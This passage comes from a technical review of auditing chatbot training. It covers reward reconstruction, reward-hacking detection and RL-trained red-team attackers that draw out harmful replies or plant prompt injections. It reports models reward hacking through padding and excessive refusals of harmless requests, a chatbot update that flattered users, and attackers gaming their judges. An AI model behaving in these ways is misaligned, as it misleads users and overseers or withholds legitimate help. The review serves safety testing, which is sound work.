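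A more basic problem with this experiment is its data. According to the paper's description, the team fitted the successful rewards to 1,500 online comments from a public collection, half labelled toxic and half not. The comments stood in for perfect examples of the models' output before and after training. A reward fitted to labelled comments is close to an ordinary toxicity classifier, so its accuracy is weak evidence that anyone can infer a reward from a chatbot's own replies.

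Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, did use replies from the models. They trained small models of 135 to 410 million parameters to be less toxic, and collected 20,000 pairs of replies for each model family. Their method, failure-aware IRL, concentrates on the pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong or can barely separate. In the maximum-margin version, each pair adds this amount to the loss:

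max(0, M − gap)

The gap is the trained model's score minus the earlier model's, and M is the required margin, here 0.8. A pair with a gap of 2 adds nothing to the loss, so it no longer changes the reward function, while a pair with a gap of 0.3 adds 0.5. Failure-aware IRL sets a larger margin for difficult pairs, or failures, and trains a separate part of the reward function on them. One version starts by treating the 20 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps as failures and lowers this share to zero over 100 rounds. Another uses toxicity labels to find failures.

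The table gives the results for the maximum-entropy version with the 410-million-parameter model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen toxic one. The last column gives the distance between the fitted and true rewards after removing differences in scale and average. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for complete opposites.

| Method | AUC | Distance from true reward |
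|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, failures found by small gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Failure-aware, failures found by toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

Among the maximum-entropy versions, the small-gap reward was the best at spotting toxic text but the furthest from the reward that had trained the model. In the paper's discussion, the small-gap version is described as having the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts this. Among the maximum-margin versions, the small-gap reward was again the furthest from the true reward, while the label-based one had both the highest AUC and the smallest distance. A tester who only wants to detect toxicity, and doesn't need to know what the chatbot's training rewarded, might still prefer the maximum-entropy small-gap version, which got 82 percent of 10,000 human-written comments right, compared with 77 percent for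 standard IRL.

One likely reason is that a trained model sometimes writes a worse reply than its predecessor by chance. If the method treats such a pair as a failure, it changes the reward sharply in the wrong direction. Patel and colleagues prove that stricter margins leave fewer rewards that fit the data, but this helps only if the true reward is still among them. They acknowledge that a small gap may reflect real ambiguity instead of an error.

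Beigi and colleagues got closer to the true rewards, with a larger model and less specialised aims. They trained Llama‑2‑7B (7 billion parameters) on five published reward models in turn, and reconstructed each one from about 50,000 pairs. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and they put two replies in the same order 84 to 88 percent of the time. For one reward model, cutting the data to 5,000 pairs lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.79. This is the best evidence that reconstruction works at all, although the team had full control over the training and sampled from exactly the right earlier model.

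### Keeping track of what the data leave open

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and reporting only the best fit hides this. Suppose a chatbot's training made its replies longer and more apologetic, and every apologetic reply in the sample is also long. The training might have rewarded length, apologies or both. Only further replies, such as short apologies, can distinguish between these explanations.

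Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore keep a whole distribution over possible rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers that a language model uses internally to represent a text:

r(y) = θ₁φ₁(y) + θ₂φ₂(y) + … + θₙφₙ(y)

Here φ₁(y) to φₙ(y) are the internal numbers and θ₁ to θₙ are the weights to be learned. The method starts with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero for each weight. It then uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that make the trained model's replies score higher. It does this in five rounds, each using new pairs and starting from the previous round's distribution.

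The distribution can distinguish doubt about which reward is right, which more data can settle, from doubt that remains because the choice is a toss-up, which more data can't settle. Suppose half the plausible rewards give reply A a 90 percent chance of being preferred to reply B, and the other half give it 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, the same as if every plausible reward had given 50 percent, so the entropy of the average is 0.693 in both cases. In the first case, the rewards' predictions have an entropy of only 0.325 each, and the difference of 0.368 measures how much those predictions differ. In the second case the difference is zero, because every reward gives the same prediction.

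In reward probing, a tester could use such a measure to tell when a high score for a random string is unreliable. The team tested the measure by inserting irrelevant marker words into prompts and trying to recognise the resulting replies. The spread of the plausible rewards separated replies to marked prompts from replies to unmarked ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.70 for the average reward.

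The spread also rose almost perfectly in step with a reply's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Bou and colleagues take this as confirmation that the method recognises unfamiliar text. However, the result follows largely from the formula. If σᵢ is the spread of weight θᵢ, then

variance of r(y) = σ₁²φ₁(y)² + … + σₙ²φₙ(y)²

The team had shifted and scaled the internal numbers to average zero on the training texts, so any text with unusual values gets a high variance regardless of the chatbot's aims. The warning is still useful, but a tester could get a similar one by measuring how unusual a reply is.

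The five rounds also reduced uncertainty less than it first appears. For Llama‑3.2‑1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the paper measures total uncertainty as the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. It fell from −196 with a single round to −897 with all five. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight, so a typical variance fell by about 29 percent. The narrower distribution doesn't guarantee a correct reward either, because it covers only rewards that are weighted sums of these numbers.

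The average reward after five rounds ranked the trained model's reply first in 75 percent of pairs for this model and 77 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. When the models were trained for helpfulness instead of low toxicity, both figures were about 73 percent.

### Training a fresh model on the recovered reward

A recovered reward can do well on held-out pairs and still be badly wrong about replies that don't appear in any pair. Retraining tests for this because it pushes the new model toward high-scoring replies, which may include some that the reward scores too highly.

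In Bou and colleagues' study, a reward's accuracy did not show how well it would work for training. The reward from the first round of data alone chose the right reply in 76 percent of pairs, slightly more than the reward from all five rounds. But when the team trained a fresh model on the first-round reward, the model stopped making sense. It answered one inflammatory prompt with "Edit. And", which is non-toxic but meaningless. Rewards from the later rounds produced fluent replies and reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward.

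Joselowitz and colleagues also retrained their two models. The table shows how likely the models were to produce toxic continuations of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that can lead to toxic text.

| Model | Before training | True reward | Recovered reward | Reward recovered from a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

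The recovered reward reproduced a real change in the smaller model. The true reward had lowered the larger model's toxicity by only 1.5 points, so there was hardly any change to reproduce. A retraining check is informative only if the original training had a clear effect. Rewards recovered from the failed runs, in which the original reinforcement learning had barely changed the models, made the smaller model more toxic.

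In Patel and colleagues' study, retraining on the true reward lowered the toxicity rate to 4 percent, compared with about 6 percent for the failure-aware reward and 9 percent for standard IRL. Beigi and colleagues used a broader test, in which GPT‑4 compared replies from the retrained and original trained models. The retrained models won 46 to 49 percent of the comparisons, depending on the reward, where 50 percent would mean that each model's replies were rated better equally often.

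Beigi and colleagues also tried to reproduce the behaviour in other ways:

| How the team trained the new model | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.2% |
| Behavioural cloning | 38.5% |
| Recovered reward | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 49.6% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model to favour one reply in each pair over the other, without a separate reward function. The model trained this way came slightly closer to the original than the one trained with the recovered reward. A model can therefore imitate the original well without a reward that a tester could inspect, and a successful retraining check can't establish that the recovered reward is correct.

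Two rewards can also produce the same behaviour on every test prompt but different behaviour on other prompts. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes this point about safety audits in general. In the refund example, one reward might penalise all insults and another only the word "idiot". If every insult in the data contains that word, both rewards will pass the check. A chatbot trained on the second could still tell a customer that he is too stupid to deserve a refund.

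### Looking for reward hacking inside the reward

Even an accurate reward is of limited use for finding faults if testers cannot interpret it. A reward's weights can reveal what a model promotes or suppresses if each weight belongs to a named property, as in the eight-property reward that Wiliński and colleagues built. Joselowitz and colleagues argue that the weights in their reward can also reveal this, but those weights apply to the language model's internal numbers, so a tester cannot tell from a large weight which property the model favours.

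Beigi and colleagues try to make the internal numbers readable with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents them as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as hedging. The reward is then the sum of the active features' contributions.

To find features linked to reward hacking, the team compares their contributions on two sets of replies, ordinary ones and known examples of hacking. Each feature gets the score

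H = (average contribution on hacked replies − average on ordinary replies) / standard deviation on ordinary replies

Suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats normally adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked replies. Its H is 3, which exceeds the team's cut-off of 2. A feature for answering the question might add 1.5 on both normal and hacked replies, so its H is 0 even though it adds more to the total reward.

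The team found 22 suspicious features for a reward that had encouraged long-winded replies. GPT‑4o described the text that activated each one, and the features fell into four groups covering elaboration, repetition, caveats and padded lists. The team found 19 features for a reward that had encouraged too many refusals, including stock refusals and hedging. They then used the total contribution of the suspicious features to pick out hacked replies, and measured how well this worked by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

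| Type of hacking | Simple rule | Original reward score | Suspicious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-training on an imperfect reward | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Long-winded replies | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Too many refusals | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The features beat the alternatives every time, but measuring length alone did fairly well on long-winded replies. The precision above 90 percent given in the abstract appears in none of the paper's tables, where the average precision is between 0.78 and 0.84.

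Knowing the features also let the team repair the model, a practical benefit that counting bad replies doesn't provide. When they retrained it with a penalty on the suspicious features, it refused 8.2 percent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 percent, and still refused 91.2 percent of harmful ones.

The first step is the weak one, because Beigi and colleagues need roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to decide which features are suspicious. They acknowledge that this limits the method to faults somebody already recognises. It can still explain those faults in more detail.

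### Faults that nobody planted

None of the four reconstruction studies reports a harmful tendency in a chatbot beyond those its researchers had planted or expected. Three mainly looked for reduced toxicity in models the researchers had trained to be less toxic. Beigi and colleagues looked for three kinds of reward hacking that earlier papers had already described. The nonsense in Bou and colleagues' retraining experiment was somewhat surprising, but it came from a fault in the recovered reward, not in the chatbot they were studying.

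Planted faults are a sensible place to start because researchers can check their findings against the fault they planted. Related work on auditing also relies on them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, that direct questions don't reveal. Auditors succeeded more often when the team had planted the behaviour with artificial documents than with demonstrations. If success depends on how a fault got into a model, results on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

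*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) extends this approach to language models working as agents. It fits a maximum-entropy reward to their actions to estimate how much they value different situations, using their internal representations from before and after they reason about a choice. This could help explain why an agent acts as it does, but the paper still doesn't address whether a fitted reward can expose an unknown harm.

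A better test would use a real failure that reached the public. OpenAI had the versions of ChatGPT from before and after the April 2025 update, which made it flatter users. A reward fitted to the difference between the two versions should have given high scores to compliments. A researcher who didn't know about the flattery could fit such a reward, read the replies with the highest scores and try to name the fault.

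### Running a judge over the same replies

A tester who already has thousands of replies from a chatbot can give them to a judge, which is usually the better choice for a harm the tester can name. In the refund example, a judge that reads replies from both versions finds that insults fell from 10 percent to 5 percent. The logarithm of 5/10 is −0.69, the same as the reward in the table. The judge provides this information without fitting anything, and also measures the current rate of insults, which the reward leaves out.

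Reconstruction compares especially badly in the toxicity studies, because the reward that trained their models was a toxicity classifier. Running that classifier on the replies would have given the true scores directly. Joselowitz and colleagues in effect did this to explain their failed runs. They compared toxicity scores from before and after training, found that most had not changed, and concluded that the training had not worked. Reconstructing the reward had led to the same conclusion, but took more steps.

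Bou and colleagues report one result in favour of reconstruction. In their test with marker words, the spread of plausible rewards separated marked from unmarked replies with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with only 0.55 to 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. But a toxicity classifier isn't designed to detect irrelevant words that aren't toxic. A judge instructed to look for odd or off-topic wording would have been a fairer comparison.

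Reconstruction also takes more work. Both approaches need a large sample of replies, and a judge reads each one once. Reconstruction also needs replies from the earlier model, a fitted reward and, for the strongest check, a complete round of reinforcement learning. Beigi and colleagues estimate that each of their repairs by reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model takes 20 to 50 GPU-hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, and retraining a model as a check uses the same kind of training. A developer could manage this, but the computing needed would rise steeply for the much larger models behind current chatbots.

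Reconstruction could be worth this effort when nobody knows what to ask a judge about. A person can rank replies by the fitted reward, which shows how strongly training seems to have favoured them, and read the top of the list. If training raised the probability of some strange reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, its ideal reward would be 6.9, far above the helpful reply's 0.51. About 50 such replies would appear in a sample of 50,000. However, so few replies might have little effect on the fit, and a reply that occurs only once in a million even after training would probably not appear in the sample.

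A tester could also give a language model batches of replies from before and after training and ask what changed. This would take much less work than fitting a reward, and the tester wouldn't have to define harm in advance. None of the four studies compares its method with this simpler one, so we don't yet know whether reconstruction reveals anything that a careful reader of the same replies would miss.

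## Searching for prompts that draw out harmful replies

Fitting a reward to a chatbot's replies, or giving those replies to a judge, can only expose faults that appeared in the replies. If nobody sent the prompts that trigger a fault, the tester won't see it. An attacker searches for those prompts. Training one repeats four steps:

1. The attacker, usually a language model, writes a prompt.
2. The target model replies.
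3. A judge scores the reply, giving higher scores to more harmful ones.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm, such as a policy gradient, makes prompts with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable.

The loop uses only the target's replies, so a tester can run it on a chatbot without access to its internal workings.

### From chosen replies to harmful ones

*Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used an early version of this loop without a judge of harm. The team trained a model to write a message that would draw a chosen reply from a chatbot, and rewarded it according to how close the chatbot's actual reply was in meaning to the chosen one. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned by imitation from 160,000 pairs of messages and replies, which the team made by sending Twitter posts to the chatbot.

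One test tried to make the chatbot give specific replies of four to six words that people had written on Twitter. The messages those people had been answering produced replies with an average similarity of 0.52 to the target replies. Messages from the prompt-writing model scored 0.53 after imitation and 0.56 after reinforcement learning. The score rose to 0.69 when the model proposed 200 messages and the team kept the best one, so most of the improvement came from trying many messages. The target replies were ordinary sentences, so the study is evidence that users could steer such a chatbot, but not that it would say harmful things.

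Perez and colleagues used a language model to write questions that might draw offensive replies from DeepMind's chatbot. They first had the model write half a million questions without training it for the task, and a classifier labelled the replies to 3.7 percent of them, or 18,444, as offensive. The success rate rose when they showed the model some of the successful questions as examples or trained it to imitate them. It rose the most, to over 40 percent, when they used reinforcement learning to reward the model whenever the classifier labelled the chatbot's reply offensive.

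### The best attacker under a penalty

An attacker trained only to get high scores may end up writing strings that no customer would type. Most methods therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural text. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in natural text, which an ordinary language model can estimate, and let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes it. If s(x) is the judge's average score for the target's replies to x, the attacker maximises

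Σ π(x) · s(x) − b · Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / p(x))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the attacker writes exactly like natural text and grows as the difference increases. The number b is the weight on this divergence.

We can find the best attacker in the same way as the maximum-entropy policy in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). At the maximum, the derivative

s(x) − b · log(π(x) / p(x)) − b

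has the same value for every prompt. This means that log(π(x) / p(x)) is s(x) / b minus a constant, which gives

π(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x) / b) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best attacker takes each prompt's natural probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose a chatbot has one weak spot. Prompts that make up 1 percent of natural text score 0.6 on average, and all others score 0.01.

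| b | Attacker's prompts that use the weak spot | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 79% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.60 |

With b at 1, the attacker's prompts barely differ from natural text, while at 0.05 almost all of them exploit the weak spot. If the score is the probability of a harmful reply, ordinary users would get one 1.6 percent of the time, whatever the attacker's success rate. An attacker is therefore good for finding the weak spot, but not for directly estimating how often users will run into it.

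IRL uses the same exponential formula in the opposite direction, to infer a reward from behaviour. If we knew only that an attacker with b at 0.1 had moved from 1 percent to 79 percent weak-spot prompts, we could work out that those prompts score 0.59 more than the others:

0.1 · [log(0.787 / 0.01) − log(0.213 / 0.99)] = 0.59

In practice, p is whatever model the developer chooses to compare the attacker with. Perez and colleagues used the version of their attacker from before reinforcement learning, which had already been trained to imitate successful questions. Their penalty therefore kept the attacker close to questions that had worked before, and only indirectly close to natural text.

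### One trick repeated

According to the formula, prompts with equal scores keep their natural proportions, so the best attacker would exploit the weak spot in many different ways. In practice, attackers often settle on one way. When Perez and colleagues used their weakest penalty, 78 percent of the attacker's questions contained the same word.

One reason is that a small b magnifies small differences in score. If one prompt scores 0.65 and an equally natural one scores 0.60, the best attacker writes the better prompt 2.7 times as often when b is 0.05, and about 150 times as often when b is 0.01. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) suggests another reason. Once the attacker has found a few prompts that work, training reinforces them, and the attacker gets no extra reward for finding different ones.

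Researchers usually measure the variety of prompts in two ways. Self-BLEU counts how many short runs of words a prompt shares with the other prompts, so a high value means little variety. The other method uses a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. This comparison should detect when two prompts make the same request in different words, which Self-BLEU can miss.

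Hong and colleagues built both measures into the reward. In simplified form, their attacker receives

s(x) − b · log(π(x) / p(x)) − λ · log π(x) + μ · N(x)

The third term is an entropy bonus, like the one in DG-AIL. N(x) measures novelty and is lower for prompts that resemble ones the attacker has already written during training, so a trick becomes less rewarding each time the attacker repeats it. An entropy bonus alone doesn't have this effect, because an attacker can have high entropy while choosing at random among the same few tricks.

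The team used GPT‑2, a small language model from 2019, as the attacker. When the target had to continue film reviews, novelty rewards greatly increased the variety of the prompts without reducing their success. When the targets were models trained to follow instructions, novelty rewards increased both variety and success. Raising b increased variety but made the attacks less effective, and sampling at a higher temperature increased variety by less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus on its own had little effect.

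*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) separated choosing what to ask for from deciding how to ask. A language model first produced thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging whether a reply met it. The attacker then learned to write prompts for these goals. In the multi-step version, it wrote several prompts in a row for the same goal and received a higher reward if each new prompt differed from the earlier ones.

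Two prompts can differ in subject but use the same trick. To measure differences in style, the team removed the part of each prompt's list of numbers that the goals could account for, then compared what was left. They also multiplied the parts of the reward instead of adding them. A prompt with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for variety has the same average as one with 0.5 for both, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. Multiplying therefore discourages the attacker from giving up on one aim to do well on another.

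The target was GPT‑4 Turbo, and a prompt succeeded if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply. Higher variety figures mean more varied prompts.

| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards, as in Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
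| Separate goals, multi-step | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Plain reinforcement learning almost always succeeded, but its prompts hardly varied. The team's methods succeeded somewhat less often but produced much more varied prompts. The comparison with attackers trained using novelty rewards is less certain, because success varied widely among the three. Their prompts also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher variety scores. An attacker can raise such scores without trying anything new, for example by adding arbitrary text, which is why Beutel and colleagues also penalised long prompts.

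More recent work has the same problem. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise an attacker's success from 34 to 85 percent on the kinds of goal it was trained on, but its successful prompts were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. A reward for variety improved some attackers but made training unstable, and some runs collapsed. On unfamiliar kinds of goal, success rose only from 21 to 29 percent. Success was zero on some of these goals because an earlier step had rewritten them and lost their details, so a zero can reflect a fault in the test rather than a safe target.

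### Prompts that users might write

Testers also need to know whether anyone would send the prompts an attacker finds. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted a method from testing aircraft and self-driving cars, which looks for the failures most likely to happen, not just for any failure. Their attacker adds text to an ordinary online conversation, the target continues it, and the attacker receives

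α · t(reply) + ζ · t(prompt and reply together) + γ · log q(prompt) / length

Here t is a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and q is the probability that the target itself would have generated the prompt at that point. The last part is higher for prompts with low perplexity, the measure used earlier to compare simulated users. The table gives results with GPT‑2 as both attacker and target.

| Source of prompts | Typical perplexity | Toxic replies |
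|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2 without training | 22 | 2.7% |
| People, from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 85 | 4.3% |
| ASTPrompter | 22 | 33.3% |
| ASTPrompter without the reward for likely prompts | 53 | 74.9% |

The trained attacker drew toxic replies twelve times as often as the untrained one, with prompts that were just as likely. When trained without the reward for likely prompts, the attacker succeeded more than twice as often as it did with the reward, but wrote less natural text. Reporting only the success rate would therefore make the less realistic attacker look better.

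Results differed widely between targets. Attackers trained against the model they were attacking drew toxic replies from TinyLlama 89 percent of the time, but from the larger Llama‑3.1‑8B only 8 percent of the time, slightly below the 9 percent for prompts written by people. The attacker trained against GPT‑2 reached 45 percent on Llama, but mostly with unlikely prompts. Their typical perplexity was about 139, compared with 24 for text from Llama without attack training.

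Many of the attacker's prompts were probably toxic themselves. In the GPT‑2 experiment, the toxicity classifier flagged 86 percent of the prompt-and-reply combinations, but only 33 percent of the replies on their own. When the team removed the reward for toxic combinations, toxic replies fell to 4.5 percent. Hardy and colleagues suggest this happened because the attacker then rarely tried toxic prompts, which tend to draw out toxic replies. For a company's chatbot, an insulting reply is more worrying when the user's message was polite.

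The measure of naturalness is also imperfect because it gives the probability that the target would write the prompt, and a support chatbot doesn't write like its customers. A model trained on users' messages, such as UserLM‑8b, would be a better choice for q.

In *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) kept prompts natural by starting from messages that people had written. Their attacker keeps, replaces, deletes or inserts words to try to draw a malevolent reply, which in this study means an offensive or objectionable one. Penalties discourage edits that change the message's meaning or make it less fluent or more malevolent.

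The judge evaluates only the final reply, so its verdict doesn't show which edits helped. Ren and colleagues therefore trained a reward function to score individual edits, raising scores for edits that led to malevolent replies and lowering them for edits that didn't. They cite guided cost learning for this step, which similarly contrasts demonstrations with a policy's samples. However, their method compares successful attacks with failed ones, and its formula has no importance weights. The failed attacks also helped little. In the basic version, the attacker did best when trained only on successful attacks. Adding a few failed ones, with a correction to their rewards, raised its success rate only from 28 to 31 percent.

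The study is a good illustration of why repeated prompts should count only once. The target was DialoGPT, an older chatbot.

| Prompts | Success, counting repeats | Success, without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ToxicBuddy, an earlier attacker | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| Ren and colleagues' attacker | 29.4% | 28.4% |

ToxicBuddy looks better in the first column only because it kept writing the same prompts. When people judged 500 samples, the new attacker again did better with repeats excluded, at 36 percent compared with 23 percent for ToxicBuddy.

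The penalties were meant to keep the edited messages from being more malevolent than the originals. They only partly worked, and the average malevolence score rose by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The edits also worked poorly on two other chatbots based on larger language models, raising the rate of malevolent replies from 10 to 15 percent on Alpaca and from 13 to 14 percent on Vicuna.

### When the attacker exploits the judge

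An attacker trained on a judge's scores learns to find prompts whose replies score high, whether or not those replies are harmful. Suppose the refund chatbot has the weak spot described above, and another 0.1 percent of natural prompts draw harmless replies that the judge wrongly scores at 0.9. In a random sample, these prompts would be a tenth as common as weak-spot prompts. But by the formula, with b at 0.05, they would make up 98 percent of the attacker's prompts. A judge that is accurate on ordinary replies can therefore be wrong about nearly all the replies an attacker finds.

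This may have happened in Hong and colleagues' best-known result, where they reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2‑7b‑chat, a chatbot whose developers had trained it to avoid them. The paper prints four examples. In one, the chatbot claims that a child can't do anything for a parent, and the classifier gives an 85 percent probability that the reply is toxic. In another, it refuses to discuss college football, saying that football isn't a real activity, and the classifier gives 51 percent. These replies are strange and wrong but hard to see as toxic. The 196 prompts are better evidence of faults in the classifier than of toxicity in the chatbot.

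Beutel and colleagues found that attackers could also earn reward from a judge in a different way without doing what the tester wanted. Their reward for success was the average of two scores, one from the moderation classifier and one for whether the reply met the goal. A reply with a full score from the classifier alone still earned half the maximum reward, and the attackers mostly relied on this. When the team counted only replies that met the specific goal, success fell to 15 percent for the single-step attacker and 3 percent for each of the two multi-step attackers.

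So the thousands of goals influenced the attacks less than the main results suggest. This problem didn't arise in a separate task, in which the attacker hid irrelevant instructions in web pages or other material that the target read. The goal's own question was the only measure of success in that task, and the multi-step attackers succeeded 35 to 42 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for a language model without training.

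A tester can detect this problem by having people read a sample of the successful attacks, or by rescoring them with a judge that wasn't used in training. A large drop in the success rate suggests that the attacker has learned to exploit the first judge's mistakes.

### More tries and longer conversations

Success rates depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Ren and colleagues' attacker succeeded with 29 percent of messages after one try and 95 percent after 18. A program that replaced words at random also improved, from 10 percent to 50. With more tries, the attacker's messages became more malevolent and less like the originals. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries, and a tester can't compare two attackers that had different numbers of tries.

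Some attackers use the result of one attempt to improve the next. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI attacker either refine one attack over several queries or make independent attempts. Refining worked better for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew with more queries.

An attacker has more chances to draw out harmful replies in a conversation of several turns. Perez and colleagues found that one offensive reply made further ones more likely, and recommended ending such conversations early. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) treats a conversation as a series of decisions, with the attacker's goal and the messages so far as the state. At each turn the attacker proposes several next messages, each starting a new branch of the conversation. The search stops when the judge reports success or the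 conversation reaches a maximum length. The attacker learns first from example attacks and then by reinforcement learning on the branches.

The number of possible conversations grows quickly with each turn. A search that tries four messages per turn for five turns and drops no branches produces 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations. A slow attacker limits how much a tester can cover, so *CoFiBreak* (2026) measures the time needed to produce an attack as well as its success and variety. It reports that SEMA, an efficient attacker trained only for success, had low variety.

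The judge's score at each turn is only a partial guide to whether a conversation will later produce a harmful reply. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tested this with an attacker that keeps a turn only if its risk score beats the best so far. After an early rise in the score, later success was two to five times as likely, but further rises added little. Conversations that had reached a score of 80 to 100 without success were usually less likely than average to succeed later. A search that always continues from the highest-scoring branch could therefore waste much of its effort.

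### Retraining the target on what the search finds

Developers can use successful attacks as training data. Hardy and colleagues paired their attacker's text with text from an untrained model, and used direct preference optimisation to train GPT‑2 to favour the untrained model's text. In later attacks, the toxicity of GPT‑2's replies was 45 percent lower on average. The tests used attackers trained by the same method, so they don't show how well the retrained model would resist a different kind of attack.

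Repairing one weak spot can also reveal another. Suppose the chatbot in our example has a second weak spot, whose prompts make up 0.1 percent of natural text and score 0.5. The first weak spot is more common and scores higher, so with b at 0.05 the attacker draws only about 1 percent of its prompts from the second, and a tester could easily overlook it.

| | First weak spot | Second weak spot | Attacker's average score |
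|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.60 |
| After the repair, same attacker | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.02 |
| After the repair, retrained attacker | 0.05% | 94.8% | 0.47 |

The first two columns of figures show how the attacker divides its prompts between the two weak spots. If the developer repairs the first weak spot and tests with the same attacker, the attacker's average score falls from 0.60 to 0.02 and the chatbot looks safe. A retrained attacker aims almost all its prompts at the second weak spot, and its average score rises to 0.47. A developer therefore needs to retrain the attacker after each repair.

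### Training attacker and target together

Joint training makes this process continuous, with the attacker and the target both learning throughout. The attacker is rewarded for drawing out harmful replies, and the target is rewarded for responding safely. This resembles adversarial learning, except that the attacker writes prompts instead of judging whether replies look human, and a separate judge decides which replies are harmful.

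The target also needs a reward for being helpful, or it could win by refusing everything. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats joint training as a game in which the attacker and target have separate objectives. The paper notes that the attacker is still useful for testing other models after training, and recommends controlling access to the attacker and its prompts.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compared joint training of the attacker and target with training the target against a fixed attacker. Joint training improved safety by a further 17 percent and scored higher on a general test of helpfulness. The jointly trained attacker kept producing varied prompts, while the prompts of an attacker trained against a fixed target steadily became less varied. We would expect this if fixing each weak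 spot forces the attacker to look for another.

However, joint training doesn't guarantee varied attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) of Microsoft trained an attacker on single messages, then on longer conversations, and finally in alternation with the target. They used several judges for different qualities and adjusted the rewards so that no judge dominated. The resulting targets were about as safe as those from competing methods and kept their general usefulness, but the attacks tended to become less varied during training. They link this to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each sample's reward with those of other samples for the same task.

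When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker together with a single target, the attacker similarly often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They had more success with many targets that had different weaknesses, because no one trick worked on all of them. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that worked on one model on the other eight. These attacks often failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's own weaknesses.

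### How OpenAI uses trained attackers

Wallace and colleagues' work is part of how OpenAI develops its commercial models. The company has trained each production model since GPT‑5.2 on attacks from trained attackers. Training for GPT‑Red, the attacker described in July 2026, started from GPT‑5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT‑5 model.

Most of this work concerns prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material such as an email or web page to make a model act against its user's wishes. This is a serious risk for models that take actions, but it is a different fault from a chatbot insulting a customer. GPT‑Red also trained on drawing out harmful replies, in single messages and longer conversations. For these tasks, the judge scored how close a reply came to the most harmful possible answer.

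OpenAI added two checks to these tasks to stop the attacker from gaming its reward. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask the target to transform it, for example by translating it. The judge might otherwise count the reply as a success even though it gives the user nothing new. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. An attack that fails these checks earns no reward, which is stricter than a penalty that the attacker can offset with a higher score.

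OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6, its latest model when the paper appeared, on prompt injections from GPT‑Red. OpenAI then repeated a set of human-written attacks from a 2025 competition, and none succeeded. When GPT‑Red wrote new attacks for the same tasks, its success rate was below 4 percent, lower than against any earlier model in the comparison. On several harder sets of attacks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT‑5.6 resisted between just over half and 89 percent. Its perfect result on old attacks therefore did not reliably predict how well it would resist new ones.

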